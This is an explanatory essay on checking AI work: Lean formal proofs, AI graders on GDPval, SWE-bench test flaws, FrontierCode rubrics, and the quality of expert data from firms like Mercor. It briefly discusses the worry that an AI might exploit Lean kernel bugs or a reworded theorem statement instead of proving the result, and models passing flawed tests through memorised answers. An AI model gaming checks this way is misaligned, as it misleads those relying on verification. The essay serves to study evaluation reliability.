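Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from established results. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the outcome, and there is no partial credit. Most mathematicians who use Lean build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

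Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts so long that few bothered, but AI models have recently made it faster. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did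 not. Lean's kernel would very probably have caught the mistake, because an unjustified change from minus to plus doesn't follow from the rules.

Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster released three results on the equations of fluid flow with Lean proofs but held back another because Lean hadn't finished checking it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

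The best example of Lean replacing expert checkers is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person almost 24 years to read at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

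They followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, which asks whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Computers checked the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. In his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom.

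Experts had already done the work that the first question required. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which came from an earlier project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Because people had fixed the statement before the proof existed, the AI could not make the problem easier by rewording it.

The checkers can have faults too. In 2026 AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through, and some users began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he knows of no AI agent that has tried this without being told to. He supervised Anthropic's Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified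 Kernels* that the compiler used to turn the checker into a working program could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both versions. Experts are still involved, but one reliable checker can be used for every later proof.

Formal checking also weakens the case for expert graders in training. In 2025, the year DeepSeek built its verifier, a system that wrote formal proofs also solved five of the six IMO problems. AI models have since become much better at writing Lean, so a developer could now have a model formalise many of its own proofs and reward those that pass. But a model's failure to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the formalisation may just be too difficult. An AI verifier is still useful for checking proofs in ordinary language and for showing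 a model where its argument went wrong.

### The right theorem, and whether it matters

A formal proof guarantees only the statement written in the code. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version uses "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

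A misstatement that makes a theorem false does little harm, because nobody can prove it and the problem soon becomes obvious. One that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If an error in a definition turned a claim about all even numbers into one about even numbers that are also odd, the proof would be trivial, since no such numbers exist, and the kernel would accept it. Someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean has to catch the error.

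A Lean expert can quickly spot the zero in Fermat's theorem, but some formal statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

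Readers also have to check which theorem the code covers. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code proved the paper's main theorem.

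AI models may help with these comparisons, but a model similar to the one that wrote the code may miss the same errors. Mathematicians' review is valuable partly because they work from their own understanding of the theorem.

A result can also be correct without being worth having. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) was written by seven specialists in formal proof who support using AI to formalise much more of mathematics. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it, for instance to find generalisations or connections between fields. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines written in 11 days, probably has little lasting value by that standard. By contrast, the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics gave mathematicians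 a reason to trust a written argument that most of them couldn't follow, though they still had to work out what they could learn from it.

This is a judgement about what mathematics is for, so a kernel can't make it, and DeepSeek's graders never learned to. Developers can bring in some of this judgement by involving mathematicians. When Claude found new results about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in 2026, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study how they related to earlier work while Claude and another employee produced the Lean proof. Avigad and colleagues single this out as work that other mathematicians built on. They contrast it with an AI-generated formalisation, by the company Math, Inc., of a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. A team of mathematicians already formalising that theorem tried to tidy up the company's code, but found it easier to discard it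 and write their own, with plenty of help from AI.

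## GDPval, software review and the limits of automatic grading

A computer can check a Lean proof because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what counts as one. Most professional work has no such rules. A lawyer's memo or an accountant's spreadsheet is good if experienced colleagues would accept it, and in 2025 OpenAI built a large benchmark, GDPval, on that principle. Software falls in between, because a computer can run a program's tests, but the people who maintain the program may still reject code that passes them.

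### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each supplied both the request and the finished file, such as a document or spreadsheet. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

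Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking from a company that tests AI models, shows one of the tasks, in which a touring band needs a one-page stage plot, a diagram each venue's crew can use to set up. The diagram must show every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs must appear beside it.

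OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main comparison. People who worked in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour. They could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In 47.6% of comparisons, the experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as at least equal to the professional's. Models lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. OpenAI then had other experts review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged GPT-5's work usable but weaker. They called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version.

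### How close the AI grader came

OpenAI also trained an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of verdicts 1 if they matched, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

The five-point gap makes the grader look better than it was. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so even a useless grader could come within 21 points of the experts. A better grader might also score higher than the experts' 70.8%. Suppose that on every task 82% of experts would prefer the same piece of work. Two experts chosen at random would agree 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of the time, but a grader that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random expert 82% of the time.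 If the experts were instead unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect grader could not beat 70.8%. The real limit is probably between 70.8% and 82%.

Agreement between the automatic grader and human experts was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. The grader was less reliable on OpenAI's own strong models, which the company would most want to compare, perhaps because AI graders tend to favour answers that resemble their own.

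The grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, so it couldn't judge a task that involved finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It struggled with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts could make a document look different from what its author intended. Better equipment can solve these problems, which have little to do with judgement. Artificial Analysis, for example, now sends comparisons with audio or video to a Gemini model that can process both directly.

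A cheap grader as good as an expert would save a lot of money. Completing one of the 220 tasks costs an average of $361 in a professional's time, and reviewing a model's attempt costs $86. Suppose a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task unless the attempt beats human work, which it did 39% of the time. The expected cost is $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $306, plus less than a dollar for the model, which is 15% less than having the professional do the task without the model. A free grader that reviewed equally well would raise the saving to 39%. This calculation leaves out the cost of any catastrophic mistake that the review misses, and OpenAI doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for experts.

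### Scores and graders in 2026

Models soon did better. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a December 2025 score of 70.9% against professionals. The research group Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so such scores should be read with attention to which measure they use.

Many of the 2026 scores come from AI graders. Artificial Analysis has models attempt the 220 public tasks, and AI judges compare one model's work with another's. It converts the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead normally wins about 64% of comparisons. In June 2026 the company replaced its single judge with a panel of three and set the professionals' own work at about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The company has since tied the scale to a DeepSeek model, so a rating alone no longer shows how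 a model compares with a professional.

In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). With margins of error around 26 points, the order of these three could be chance. The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude models hold nine of the top 15 places, but OpenAI also has a model on the panel and none in the top 15, so judges favouring their own company's models can't alone explain the ranking.

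Professionals wrote these tasks but did not compare any of this work. The 65.7% agreement was measured for OpenAI's older grader, so it doesn't show how reliable the new panel is. The ratings are probably good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are weaker evidence of what a professional would prefer than the 2025 comparisons are.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail until the problem is solved, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of coding ability.

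METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied what automatic tests miss. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
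|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the four submissions that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The sample is tiny, though, and the reviewers did not work on these projects.

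For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

The maintainers would have accepted 68% of the human-written changes. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points below their test scores on average. By the adjusted figures, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

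Some of the rejected changes contained bugs, didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Better tests might have caught these faults. Maintainers rejected the rest because the code was long-winded, ignored the project's conventions or was otherwise poorly written, which ordinary tests don't measure.

METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. But the models had only one attempt, while human contributors can normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do much better.

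The standard itself is also uncertain, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Yet they rated about 85% of these changes at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject good work. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and about 16% of the whole benchmark.

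In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One description covers a single fix to a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues.

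Some models passed unfair tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it used memorized information about a later version of the software, in which the developers had added a setting that the tests required but the description didn't.

METR had found far fewer good solutions among the failures. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, and it asked whether the tests were fair. Even when a test is unfair, the code that fails it may be wrong anyway, or it may work but not be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

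OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents that could read and run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

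By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, more than the share of tasks that had sound tests by either count. Some of those passes must therefore have come on broken tasks, because the tests were too easy to satisfy or the model guessed or remembered details missing from the description.

Expert engineers completed about 5,100 individual reviews to build SWE-bench Verified, but the 82 faulty problems still got in. Many of the faults probably became noticeable only when a model good enough to solve the problems kept failing them.

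### Turning a professional's standards into criteria

Benchmark developers can also ask maintainers to write down what they would accept. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how Cognition, which sells coding agents, worked with more than 20 maintainers on 150 tasks. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, compared with about five minutes per question for ClinAlign's physicians.

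Each maintainer decided which criteria should be "blockers", and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The benchmark also runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. If a test might reject a good solution over something trivial, such as a function's name, an AI model adapts the test to fit the solution. AI graders follow written instructions to judge qualities such as readability.

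The maintainers then tested their own criteria by writing a deliberately bad solution to see whether it could pass, and a good but unusual one to see whether it would fail. They also wrote four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores spread out sensibly.

One task asks for a single function that handles all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same either way, so a test that checks only the output would pass the code. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

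In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, but stronger models have come out since. Cognition benefits commercially from a test that makes coding look unsolved, but anyone can check that the fault in the warning example is real. Artificial Analysis now includes a second version of FrontierCode in its main index, with GPT-6 Luna as the AI grader.

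Specialists have also written criteria for law and finance. *PRBench* (2025) contains more than 1,100 tasks from experts in the two fields and over 19,000 criteria, or about 17 per task. With that many criteria, a grader can examine how an answer reaches its conclusion. Models often reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which a grader would miss by checking only the final answer.

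Long rubrics can still leave out something decisive. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, studied how human experts choose between two thorough pieces of legal work, and the experts named hallucinations (statements a model has made up) as a main factor. Artificial Analysis previously scored Harvey's legal benchmark by the share of criteria a model met, so a made-up claim might not lower the score, as on HealthBench. The current version checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a serious hallucination.

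The new legal score also counts only work that meets every criterion. This suits a profession in which one bad error can ruin a document, but it magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. Suppose an AI judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria would pass only 0.95¹⁷, or 42%, of the time. Artificial Analysis uses three judges and reports the share of them that passed every criterion, but that share would still average 42%. Taking a majority vote on each criterion first would raise the figure to about 88%.

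### Which errors stronger models remove

An automatic grade can be wrong because the grader doesn't know enough about the subject or the workplace, or because nobody wrote down a criterion that matters. The grade for the band's stage plot could be wrong for any of these reasons.

"Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, so it is on the left of a plot drawn with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. A grader that reversed the two sides would mark a correct plot wrong. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, as larger labellers did in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but a grader may still miss errors that it shares with the model it grades.

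Suppose the drummer told the technician on the phone that they would be bringing a second microphone. Even a very capable grader would mark the extra microphone as a mistake if it saw only the written request. A company could supply the missing information by giving the grader access to messages and past work, and stronger models can make better use of that access. OpenAI's agents, for instance, read the surrounding code to decide whether a vague task description was unfair or whether the project's conventions supplied the missing details.

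Lack of context also affects the model doing the work. When OpenAI cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised company software or conversations with other people. Its scores and 65.7% agreement therefore come from tasks where the grader had most of what it needed, and agreement could well be lower in an ordinary office.

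The last kind of error involves criteria that nobody stated. A crew member may need to read the plot in a dark corridor, so the labels have to be large, but the request doesn't mention this. Professionals may not think to mention it either. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which examines AI graders in dietetics and mental health, describes specialist evaluation as a mix of analysis, intuition, pattern recognition and practical experience. Someone who relies on intuition can reject bad work without having a rule ready to explain why.

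Stronger models can learn some unwritten standards, especially those that many workplaces share. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Stating a standard can also help immediately. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its documents for common formatting faults, the experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

But someone has to notice that a criterion is missing, and AI reviewers have been worse at this than experts. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the two groups differed most over tests that checked too little of what the task required. This was the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents named it most often for only 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness when AI models wrote their own grading criteria. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both studies, so the gap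 may already be smaller.

When maintainers disagree about a convention, as the psychiatrists did about disclaimers, even a perfect grader needs to know whose standard to apply.

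## Mercor and the control of expert data quality

FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and tested their own criteria by trying to defeat them. A developer that wants thousands of expert-written tasks can rarely recruit so carefully, so it often buys them from a data company. These companies, of which Mercor is one of the largest, hire strangers, usually for short projects, and must check the quality of their work.

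### From job advert to client

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers. They changed the business after many AI developers asked them for professionals who could produce training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for an article published in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026. The article also appeared in Chinese, as 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

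One of the workers, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing and lost that work to ChatGPT. An advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install software that monitored her computer.

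Katya joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

A pharmacist on such a project might write the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, a reply that includes the emergency warning, and a criterion that awards points for the warning. The developer could then use the reply as instruction data and the criterion for reinforcement learning or testing.

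Other projects divide these jobs among different people. Some workers grade other people's rubrics, and some write out their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. In the most elaborate projects, lawyers, bankers or consultants act as a team at an invented company, in one case a mining company considering a move into data centres, and produce a hundred or more files. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that an AI model fails.

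The secrecy probably lowers data quality. Coyne warns that labels become inconsistent when annotators don't know whose standard to apply, and these workers often don't know who the client is or what the data is for. A pharmacist who can't tell whether a rubric will train a chatbot for patients or test one for doctors has to guess how many points to give the emergency warning.

Projects can also stop without notice. Katya's project paused after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to make the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly all the workers told Dzieza that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Wilkins reported in Futurism in late 2025 that Mercor was ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates.

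Other companies treat workers similarly. Four people who had trained AI for Uber told Business Insider that the job paid more per hour than their earlier AI training work, but that the scheduling was chaotic (Bitter, 2026, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*). Workers need time to learn what a rubric's writers want, and much of that learning is lost if a project ends within days.

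### What Mercor says about its experts

Recruiters advertise high rates for some specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, lists $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. But Katya's experience suggests that a worker's income depends at least as much on the hours available as on the rate.

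In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its 2025 valuation. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train AI models. In March, Mercor said about 30,000 people worked on its platform each week, or 0.6% of five million. Unless that weekly figure has grown enormously since, nearly everyone in the network does no work on the platform in any given week.

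Foody also claims that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it, and that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. This is a sales argument, and he cites no experiment comparing expert data with anything else. The claim is hard to reconcile with Rufus-Air, which did well without any new human annotation. The valuation is good evidence that investors expect developers to keep buying expert data, but weak evidence of how much the data improves a model.

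His claim that models lack information about how a particular company does things is more convincing. In OpenAI's GDPval experiments, GPT-5 did worse when the requests left out context. But a company's systems and standards are known mostly to its own staff, and a freelance lawyer who has never worked there would have to learn them too.

### Why a credential does not guarantee good feedback

A medical degree is good evidence that someone once knew a lot of medicine, but not that they know the particular drug in question, had time to look it up, or can turn their judgement into criteria that others can apply. Clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study often failed at the last of these.

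A developer can also waste expertise by sending people the wrong questions. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, used to let the people rating the Gemini model's answers skip prompts far outside their field. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports, based on guidance seen by TechCrunch, that in December 2024 GlobalLogic told them, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". The raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

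Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A rater who knows no pharmacology can judge whether a reply about warfarin is clearly laid out. This does no harm if the developer records the rating as a judgement of layout. But if the rater gives one overall score and the developer ignores the note, a clear but dangerous reply could get a high score.

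Raters may also have very little time. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a report about a GlobalLogic worker who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Even a well-qualified pharmacist might not have time to check an unfamiliar drug interaction and write a careful judgement.

In other cases, the people doing the work may not have been experts at all. Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with authorities in the relevant fields. Futurism reports that, according to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models. Scale responded that it had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached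 customers. The documents are strong evidence that Scale failed to control who did the work, but weaker evidence about what Google received.

Real experts under pressure also use chatbots. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot check whether the result looked AI-written and, if it did, make it sound more human.

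Data companies forbid this, and their staff described constantly struggling to filter out AI-written text. The usual justification is that models get worse when they learn from other models' output, though Lambert considers this worry outdated for filtered data. A simpler objection is that the client pays for an expert's judgement and gets text it could have generated itself for almost nothing. But AI tools don't necessarily lower quality. In the Skywork experiment, labels became much more useful when the annotators could use search engines and AI models. A company that allowed such tools openly could at least find out which parts of an answer the expert had checked.

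Monitoring can make the problem worse. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris worried that Mercor would remove him for being slow, so he read instructions with the timer off and finished long tasks unpaid. If many people do this, the recorded times are too short, and a manager who relies on those times will set limits that workers who record all their hours can't meet.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

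Careful recruitment of specialists doesn't prevent errors either. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists around the world in mathematics, science and other fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that expert reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

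In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used one of its agents and independent experts to compare the official answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

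Much of this probably came from how the organisers chose the questions. They kept a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and AI models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions then make up 50 of the remaining 240, or about 21%, up from 5%.

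A data company that pays experts for questions a model answers incorrectly, as Mercor does, runs the same risk. If nobody checks the experts' answers independently, an expert whose own answer is wrong can be paid for a question the model answered correctly.

Scale AI had already run a bounty programme for people who reported serious errors, but it ended in March 2025, four months before the audit appeared. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves and found that experts disputed about 18% of them, compared with 15.4% of all the exam's public questions. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

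A team at Alibaba went through the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, certified 668 questions without changes, repaired and certified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs affected only the published explanation, which plays no part in scoring. The table shows how models' scores changed on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover questions where the team changed the question itself or its official answer:

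| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Only the changed questions could affect a model's overall score, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the total. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or about 26%, and the figure is almost the same for the other three models in the table. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions needed a repair that mattered for scoring, though some of these repairs only corrected the notation.

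Before the repairs, all four models did far worse on these questions than on the exam as a whole, but afterwards they did at least as well. Many of the questions that seemed hardest were apparently hard because they were flawed.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The Alibaba team used AI models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so its corrections may favour the answers such models give. But experts made the final decisions, and some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept everything. The writer of the official answer knew the hardware well and answered that the model would accept slightly less, because real chips introduce small numerical differences, but the question was about the theory.

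### Ways to check expert work

It often makes sense to check the instructions before checking the experts, because clearer rules can raise agreement considerably, as they did in the study of political texts. A calibration round can have a similar benefit. Several experts label the same small batch, compare their answers and clarify the rules before the main work. But practice alone may not be enough. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study trained together for 90 minutes and still disagreed badly about boundaries, partly because the rubric combined two requirements in one score.

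During the main work, the company can have two people judge each item independently and send only the disagreements to a third, which is called adjudication. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent:

- They agree on the right answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on the wrong one 1% of the time.
- The third person sees the remaining 18% and gets nine tenths of them right, which adds 16.2%.

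After adjudication, 97.2% of the labels are correct. A majority vote among three people would be equally accurate, but adjudication needs an average of only 2.18 judgements per item instead of three, a useful saving at $170 an hour. The calculation fails if the experts share a mistaken belief, because they then agree on the wrong label and nobody reviews it.

A single expert's objection isn't reliable either. In the exam organisers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disputed share was 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. More than a quarter of the questions that drew an objection were therefore not flagged once the other reviewers' views were counted.

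Zhai and colleagues' procedure combines several of these checks. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the explanation separately, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts compared the results and accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity. In the second stage, two expert teams each independently proposed a repair for every fixable question, correcting the question first, then the solution, then the answer. AI models checked the proposals for consistency, and in-house experts chose one or combined them.

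Having two teams work separately matters because people who see a proposed correction first may simply approve it. The researchers also attempted repairs only in fields where experts could settle the answer objectively, such as mathematics and chemistry. They put questions they couldn't resolve in the uncertain group and recorded what kind of specialist might resolve them. A data company under deadline pressure has a reason to guess instead, since clients usually pay for finished items.

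Companies can also mix in items with known answers to find out which workers are reliable. If passing requires 17 correct answers out of 20, a worker who is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, while one who is right 70% of the time has only an 11% chance. This is a strong test, and it takes only a few minutes if the questions are short. But if four of the 20 official answers are wrong, an expert who makes no mistakes scores 16 and fails. Given the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam, this is a realistic danger with difficult questions.

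The method is also too expensive for long tasks. Twenty tasks of three and a half hours at $45 an hour would cost $3,150 per person tested. It is cheaper to test a rubric directly, by checking whether its criteria score a good answer above a bad one, as Shah and colleagues and the FrontierCode maintainers did. Learning each annotator's reliability during training, as REALM does, avoids the cost of known answers but doesn't work on written answers.

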